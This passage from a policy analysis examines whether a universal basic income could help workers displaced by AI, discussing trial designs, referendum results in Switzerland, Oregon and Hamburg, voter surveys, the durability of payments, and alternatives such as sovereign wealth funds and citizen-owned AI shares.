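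*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of how workers and employers find each other to show that a basic income could, in theory, raise or lower pay. The income gives workers a better fallback, which could help them bargain for higher pay, but it could also lead them to accept lower pay for a more pleasant job. A graduate who took a job at a charity for that reason might be happy with the choice, but the earnings data would show only the lower pay.

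### Trials during the rise of AI

Google helped to fund recent trials in the San Francisco Bay Area. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) reports that they paid about $1,300 a month for a year. The New York Times followed some of the recipients, including a mother in Santa Cruz with a 14-month-old son. Within three months, her own mother and sister had moved in, and she was supporting all of them while studying at a community college. The reporter, Eli Tan, thought small things such as a birthday trip to an amusement park had made "all the difference".

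Such stories show what cash means to people with very little, but not what would have happened without it, and this family's problems differed from those of a displaced programmer. The AI Dividend pilot selects workers harmed by AI, but it has money for only 25. Even with a very large comparison group, its estimate of the effect on employment would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

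Some advocates think cash is best used to help people through difficult changes. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) draws on more than 250 American schemes to argue that cash is valuable during life's transitions. Losing a career is such a transition, but most participants in the pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed were women with children, in households with an average income of about $19,000, and they faced different kinds of change.

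### A trial that would answer the question

A useful trial would recruit people who have just lost well-paid jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and new graduates from the most exposed majors. Unemployment offices could find the first group. Rhode Island has already run a large experiment this way. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports that the state randomly assigned 23,549 benefit claimants in 2022 and 2023 to test a return-to-work programme, which saved $2.64 for each dollar spent. The state tracked claimants' earnings through its wage records. Graduates without a work history don't appear in unemployment or wage records, so universities would have to help find them.

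A lottery would divide the participants into groups, each with a different offer:

- existing benefits only
- $12,000 a year for ten years, whatever they earn
- $35,000 a year for ten years, which would replace half of the lawyer's loss
- wage insurance that pays half of the difference between old and new pay
- a subsidised job

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a payment large enough to matter to a professional has a different effect from a smaller one. The last two groups would test whether help tied to a loss or to work does better. A scheme in Marienthal, Austria, that guaranteed work to unemployed people is a precedent for the subsidised job. EconfIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by researchers who helped to evaluate both that scheme and the German basic income, considers job guarantees and basic income together.

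Researchers would need to use tax records to count self-employment, which employers' records miss. They should also measure missed mortgage payments, partners' working hours, mental health and how much people still use their training.

If 80% of participants would have found work anyway, the trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points in that share. Paying one group $12,000 a year for ten years would cost about $350 million. American pilots have already paid out more than that, $481 million by Corinth and Mayhew's count, but most were too small to measure an effect on employment.

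The tax is the hardest part to test. Researchers could reduce each person's payment by 19.4% of their earnings, which has the same effect as a UBI with a tax. But anyone earning more than about $62,000 would then owe money, and nobody would volunteer for that. A trial could therefore test the scheme on people who would gain from it, such as the clerk, but not on a lawyer earning $110,000 who would help pay for it.

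To measure effects on the whole labour market, a trial would have to pay everyone in randomly chosen towns, as the Kenyan trial did in villages. Paying everyone in 20 towns of 10,000 adults each would cost $2.4 billion a year. Even then, most of the money would come from outside the towns, and residents would know that the payments would end.

A ten-year trial starting in 2027 could report on job searches and retraining by about 2029, but not on careers until the mid-2030s. If professional jobs disappear as fast as some AI company leaders predict, governments will have to decide before they have the results.

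## Whether voters would adopt a basic income and keep it

So far, most voters and governments asked to decide on a basic income have rejected it, including proposals for small trials. AI could change this by threatening the jobs of well-paid, politically influential people. But those people might prefer to protect their jobs, and later governments could cut any basic income that voters adopted.

### What voters and governments have decided

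| Place and year | Proposal or scheme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2016 | A UBI for all residents; campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month per adult | 77% voted against |
| Ontario, 2018 | A three-year guaranteed income trial, already running | A new government cancelled it |
| Four US states, 2023–2024 | Bans on local guaranteed income schemes | Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed them |
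| Oregon, 2024 | About $1,600 a year for every resident, from a tax on large companies' sales | More than three quarters voted against |
| Hamburg, 2025 | A three-year trial for up to 2,000 people | 62.7% voted against |
| Marshall Islands, 2025 | About $200 every three months for each resident citizen | The government began paying it |

Every Swiss canton voted against the basic income proposal. In VOX, a survey of voters after national ballots, opponents mostly said that the country could not afford the scheme or that people would work less. The proposal did not set the amount of the income or the tax to fund it, so campaigners could not show individual voters that they would be better off.

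Oregon's Measure 118 did name a tax, 3% of a company's sales in the state above $25 million, and the payment would have been too small to live on. It still lost by about the same margin as the Swiss proposal. Opponents, including leading politicians from both parties, warned that companies would raise their prices and that the state budget would suffer. The result gives some reason to doubt that voters would accept a UBI if companies paid for it, although companies can pass on a sales tax more easily than a tax on profits.

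Hamburg's voters only had to approve a trial. The bill's explanatory notes in the Amtlicher Anzeiger (2025), the city's official gazette, describe a negative income tax for everyone living in selected neighbourhoods, regardless of need. Payments would have depended on each person's own income, but not on their savings or a partner's income. Walzberg reports in *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum* that the full amount in 2025 would have been €1,346 a month plus health insurance, and that campaigners put the cost to the city at around €50 million.

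Every party in the city parliament except the Left opposed the bill. The Social Democrats and Greens called it too expensive, said that other trials had already answered the question, and objected that a payment reduced by other income was not unconditional. Researchers at the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions, feared that a future government could use the cost of a basic income to justify abolishing other benefits, including pensions, and that employers would pay lower wages if the state covered part of people's living costs.

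A court had already stopped the campaigners' first bill in 2023. The court accepted that a German state may run a temporary trial alongside federal benefits, but set standards for how clearly a bill and its explanation must inform voters (Hamburgisches Justizverwaltungsblatt, 2023).

District support for Hamburg's basic income trial ranged from 27.8% in Wandsbek to 49.7% in Hamburg-Mitte, the central district, according to Statistikamt Nord's *Endgültiges Ergebnis des Volksentscheides "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen"* (2025). Low incomes alone cannot explain the differences, because Harburg is also one of the poorer districts and only 32.8% voted yes there. On the same day, 53.2% of Hamburg's voters approved a stricter climate law, according to Statistikamt Nord's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide* (2025), so they were not against costly new laws in general. To pass, the basic income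 trial needed at least 262,609 yes votes as well as a majority, and it fell about 50,000 votes short of that minimum.

Ontario's trial ended without a vote. The Progressive Conservatives had said before the 2018 election that they would let it continue, but they cancelled it within weeks of taking office, calling it expensive and a disincentive to work. About 4,000 people had been counting on three years of payments. Some of them went to court, but in 2019 the judges declined to reverse the cancellation because they regarded it as a government decision about policy and spending. The government never evaluated the trial's results, so they cannot have been the reason for cancelling it.

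In the United States, state legislatures have overruled cities and counties. The four states in the table all had Republican majorities, and the sponsors of the bans argued that cash without work makes people dependent. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative lobby group, campaigned for such laws. The Texas attorney general sued Harris County, which includes Houston, over a plan to pay about 1,900 poor households $500 a month. The Texas Supreme Court blocked the payments in 2024 while the case continued.

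The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, made its first basic income payments in November 2025. They come to about $800 a year, too little to live on but roughly a tenth of the country's output per person. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped build, partly as compensation for nuclear tests. Residents therefore did not have to decide which of them would pay in more than they received, the question on which most other proposals have failed.

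### Whether people at risk want a UBI

Using the 2016 European Social Survey, Clau Dermont and David Weisstanner found in *Automation and the future of the welfare state* (2020) that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were no more likely than others to support a basic income. Marius Busemeyer and Alexander Sahm analysed the same survey and also found no significant link between automation risk and support. The workers at risk did want more redistribution in general.

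The wording of the question may explain part of this, because the survey described a tax-funded payment that would "replace many other social benefits". A machine operator in Germany who lost a job would normally get unemployment benefit linked to past wages, and might reasonably prefer to keep that benefit. Support also varied between countries, from about a third of people in Norway to four fifths in Lithuania, and tended to be lower where existing benefits were generous.

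In these surveys, low pay predicts support for a UBI better than automation risk does. People on low incomes are more favourable whether or not a machine could do their job, presumably because they would gain from the payment immediately.

For better-paid workers, the most relevant study is by Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda (2019), who used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. People in routine jobs wanted more redistribution than people in other jobs, and the difference was larger among those with higher incomes. Thewissen and Rueda attribute this to the better paid having more to lose. But the surveys measured whether people wanted governments to reduce income differences, and people who want that may still oppose a UBI.

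All three studies also measure risk by how routine a job is. Lawyers and programmers count as safe by that measure, so the studies cannot show how professionals react when AI threatens their work.

Experiments suggest that warning people about automation does little by itself to change their policy views. In three survey experiments in *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The workers became more convinced that machines threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration did not change. In a later experiment, Anil Menon and Zhang asked 2,440 Americans to read forecasts in which highly capable AI arrived in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs, but no more supportive of retraining or a UBI. Reading about a threat affects people much less than losing half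 their income would, so these experiments provide little evidence of how people would react to real losses.

In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, but support for a UBI depends more on who would pay for it. When Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans in 2018 about a UBI for people who lose their jobs to AI, 48% were in favour. Fewer than half of these supporters would pay higher taxes to fund it, while about 80% thought that companies benefiting from AI should pay more. A payment only for displaced workers is not strictly a UBI. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2020 about $1,000 a month for all adults, 45% were in favour and 54% against.

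### A new constituency or a professional lobby

There is a good argument that AI will make a UBI more popular. Philipp Rehm, Jacob Hacker and Mark Schlesinger (2012) found that a welfare programme has broader support when many of the people at risk are better off than when most are poor. Unemployment used to threaten factory workers far more than lawyers, but if AI puts both at risk, they have a reason to vote for the same protection. Professionals also vote more, give more money to candidates and know more people in government and the media. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, lists white-collar workers among UBI's new backers.

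The opposite prediction is that professionals will work out what a UBI would cost them. In the earlier example, a 19.4% tax on earnings funds $12,000 for everyone, and the lawyer on $110,000 pays a net $9,300. Suppose the lawyer has a probability *p* of being out of work for the whole of next year. Then

expected gain = *p* × $12,000 − (1 − *p*) × $9,300

The lawyer gains on average only if *p* is above 44%. But people also value security, because $12,000 matters more to someone who has just lost a salary than to someone who still has one. Suppose the lawyer cares equally about a given percentage change in income at any level, and would receive $13,000 in unemployment benefit after losing the job. The UBI is then worth supporting once *p* reaches 12%.

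But at a 12% risk, insurance among lawyers would be a much better deal than a UBI. If 12 lawyers in every 100 lost their jobs, the other 88 could give each of them $45,000 by contributing about $6,100 each. The UBI would cost a working lawyer $9,300 and pay an unemployed one only $12,000, because most of the money would go to people who earn less. A purely self-interested lawyer would therefore choose the insurance, unless the job losses looked permanent.

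Professionals can also try to prevent the losses. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months and won limits on studios' use of AI. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Such a law protects therapists' incomes, though it may protect patients too. In a Spanish survey, Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that people worried about technology were more inclined to want governments to slow it than to compensate those who lose from it.

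The graduate who never got a programming job has much less to protect. Earning $35,000 in a shop, she would gain about $5,200 a year from the UBI after tax, while a rule against replacing programmers with AI might help only those who already have programming jobs. In Pew's poll, young adults were also much more likely than older ones to favour a UBI. New graduates are therefore more likely than established lawyers to become a new group of supporters. However, young people vote less, and their parents may be better placed to argue for a UBI.

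Timing is also a problem. Martin Gilens found in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that when rich and middle-income Americans disagree, policy tends to follow the rich. Professionals therefore have the most influence while they are still well paid, which is when a UBI would cost them most. By the time their incomes have fallen enough for them to gain from it, they may have less influence, although politicians could still find it hard to ignore a large group that has recently lost income and status.

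### Governments in late 2026

Germany's conservative-led government has come closest to reconsidering a UBI, but has not proposed one. In March 2026, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. In October he told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that he would no longer use the term, which he considered too loaded, but would still look closely at the concept. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* also reports that he proposed taxing the "extremely high" revenue from AI.

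Wildberger backed away from that proposal the same day, saying he wanted growth and was "not talking about new taxes", though he did not rule out a tax later, according to *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026). He had not named a rate, tax base or date, and the revenue was meant for retraining people for jobs such as skilled trades and care. By 24 November he was describing an AI tax as a long-term option, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

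Chancellor Friedrich Merz was more cautious. Asked on 2 November whether AI would make a basic income necessary, he said he had long been reserved about the idea and saw its "many disadvantages". But he added that AI would change work so fundamentally that politicians would have to think about many of these questions in the next few years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) calls this a hint of sympathy in its headline. Merz committed himself to nothing, and his remarks were notable mainly because his party usually rejects the idea.

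The main proposals in the US Congress are either smaller than a UBI or a different kind of policy. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman's Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Act would run a three-year national trial with 20,000 people, half of whom would receive a monthly payment equal to the local rent of a two-bedroom home. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Bernie Sanders's bill goes furthest, creating a public fund with a 50% stake in AI companies, but it concerns ownership more than a guaranteed monthly sum.

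British politicians have been more willing to talk publicly about a basic income. Jason Stockwood, then the investment minister, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "some sort of UBI" might be needed for workers in industries that AI wipes out, though it was not government policy. Andy Burnham, a senior Labour politician, had earlier called it an idea "whose time has come". Nicholson replies that paying each adult around £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year, about as much as the National Health Service. Yet each adult would receive only £4,800 a year, a small fraction of a professional salary.

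Nicholson also expects a UBI to raise prices for things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as housing and healthcare. That is a serious risk if governments create new money to fund the UBI. If they fund it through taxes, prices would rise mainly for things that recipients buy more of than the taxpayers did, plausibly including cheap rented housing.

### Objections from the free market and the left

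Bourne objects to both the cost and the timing of a UBI. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of the federal budget, and he sees no point in debating this to solve "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". He expects people to move into new work as AI takes over more tasks. His objection to the timing is stronger than his objection to the cost, because the $3.7 trillion is a gross figure and unemployment was 4.3% when he wrote in April 2026. But it is an argument against a UBI meant for mass unemployment, and the losses researchers have found so far are mostly lower starting pay and fewer openings for young people.

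The anthropologist Jason Hickel opposes a UBI because he thinks it gives people too little. In a series of posts in December, Hickel (2026) argues that AI embodies the published work of all humanity and so should belong to everyone. He says a UBI would leave it in private hands and give "crumbs" to people who had lost their bargaining power as workers. He points out that Thomas Paine proposed payments to everyone in the 1790s so that landowners could keep their land.

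Hickel and Van Parijs start from nearly the same premise, that today's wealth is largely inherited from earlier generations, but they disagree about whether people should receive a share of the income or control of the assets. Hickel asks how anyone could enforce a right to the income "if not through collective ownership", and who would decide what to do with the profits left after paying the UBI. But collective ownership raises a similar problem, because somebody has to manage the assets for the public, and the public needs a way to control the managers.

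### Whether the payments would last

Hickel's question matters most if AI replaces nearly all labour. The Intelligence Curse, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states came to care about ordinary people partly because they needed them. Educated, healthy and free workers made a country richer and stronger than its rivals, and they could also strike. If machines do the work, governments gain less from looking after people, and people can no longer threaten to strike.

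Drago and Laine doubt that politics would make up for this. They rely on Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*, in which large reductions came from mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from peaceful choice. They also expect governments competing over AI to court the owners of capital. A national UBI would probably exclude foreigners, so a person's income could depend on whether their country had a share of the AI industry.

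Scheidel's history is weaker evidence about a UBI than about equality, because a payment that keeps everyone out of poverty can still leave the owners of AI enormously rich. In a much richer economy, the payment would also cost them only a small part of their income. That makes it easier to afford, but it does not explain why they would keep paying.

The best reply comes from *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), which notes that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it hardly needs, above all pensioners, but also disabled and destitute people. The paper explains how this can be stable even if taxpayers are selfish. The legal system punishes rich people who evade tax. Other taxpayers fund that system, and each keeps paying because it would punish them too. As long as most taxpayers expect the others to comply, nobody gains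 by being the first to stop.

But pensioners have advantages that people displaced by AI might lack. Most of them paid contributions for decades and regard the pension as earned. Younger people expect to grow old and want the system to survive until then. Most pensioners also have children who work and vote. Recipients without these advantages have fared worse. In 1996, the US Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with fixed grants to the states, time limits and work requirements. It has not raised the basic grant since, so the grant has lost much of its value to inflation.

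Like a pension, a UBI goes to everyone. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998 that benefits for the whole population keep more support than benefits for the poor, because the middle class defends them. This gives a UBI an advantage over a guaranteed income, but only if the middle class sees itself as a beneficiary, and most well-paid professionals would pay more towards a UBI than they received from it.

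Even a universal payment can lose much of its value without a vote to abolish it. Iran began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month in 2010, when this was a substantial sum for a poor household. The government then left the amount unchanged for more than a decade while prices rose many times over. A law linking a UBI to prices or average income would prevent this loss, but a later parliament could repeal it.

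The Gulf monarchies are the closest existing case of states that do not depend on their citizens' work. Oil funds most government spending, and citizens receive public jobs, cheap energy and other benefits. These benefits have lasted for decades, which counts against the most pessimistic version of Drago and Laine's argument. But citizens have little say in how much the rulers give them, and the migrants who do much of the work are mostly excluded. This makes Drago and Laine's fears more plausible for political power than for subsistence.

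If AI lowers professionals' pay but leaves them employed, these concerns are much less pressing. A lawyer earning $110,000 still pays taxes and can still go on strike or leave the country.

### Whether owning capital would be safer

Trammell and Ho rank methods of sharing AI's gains by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. The table follows their ranking and adds the most obvious ways each method could fail.

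| Arrangement | What a citizen controls | What could end the income |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners stop giving |
| UBI | A vote for the government that taxes the owners | Parliament cuts the payment, or companies leave |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for the government that holds the shares | Parliament spends the returns on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in the citizen's own name | The state seizes them, other owners withhold dividends, or the citizen sells |
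| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and the power to shut down some of the machines | The state or the companies disable the switches |

If an AI company moves its headquarters and data centres abroad, the government may lose the tax revenue, but a fund or individual that owns shares in the company still has a right to its dividends. Shares can also carry votes on how the company behaves.

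The kill switches are Trammell and Ho's extreme case, which they admit may sound cartoonish. Each person would own some physical equipment and could turn it off, much as workers today can withdraw their labour. One person's switch would achieve little, so people would still have to organise, as strikers do. If the equipment ran a hospital or a power grid, using the switches could kill people. The proposal mainly shows how much physical control people would need to replace the power they now have as workers.

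Alaska's experience shows that a public fund can survive while its payments are cut. The state constitution protects the capital in Alaska's oil fund but not the yearly dividend. In 2016, with oil revenue falling, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, which left residents with no more right to the fund's income than to an ordinary benefit. Politicians have argued over the amount almost every year since, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

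Shares held by individuals are harder for a government to take, because it has to seize property from millions of named owners. Hungary still did this in 2010 and 2011, when it told about three million people with private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved the money to the state. Nearly all of them moved it. A government that no longer needed its citizens' goodwill could do the same with AI shares.

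Shares also give little control when other people own most of them. If the public holds 5% of an AI company, the other owners can outvote it on everything, including whether to pay a dividend. They might prefer to spend decades of profits on more data centres. Citizens' shares would then be worth more, but citizens would have no more money to live on unless they sold the shares and gave up the protection.

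Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should provide capital when people could buy it with their UBI. They compare providing capital to giving people food stamps instead of cash. They see three possible reasons to do it. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. A government can manage investments more cheaply than millions of small savers can. And widely spread ownership protects everyone from domination by a few owners, a benefit individuals have little reason to consider when they decide how much to save. The displaced lawyer illustrates the first reason, even without any misjudgment, since someone with a $42,000 mortgage bill will not put $12,000 a year into shares.

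Individually owned shares seem safer than a cash payment that parliament can cut in any budget, though a government that wanted to could take either. Their advantage also depends on when people get them. Mureithi agrees with the German campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen that a basic income should be in place before a crisis in the labour market, and the case for starting early is even stronger for shares. A cash payment can begin within months of a vote, but a public stake large enough to live on would take decades to build at market prices. A government that wanted to build it faster would have to take shares from their present owners, which would be easier while those owners still depended on other people's work.
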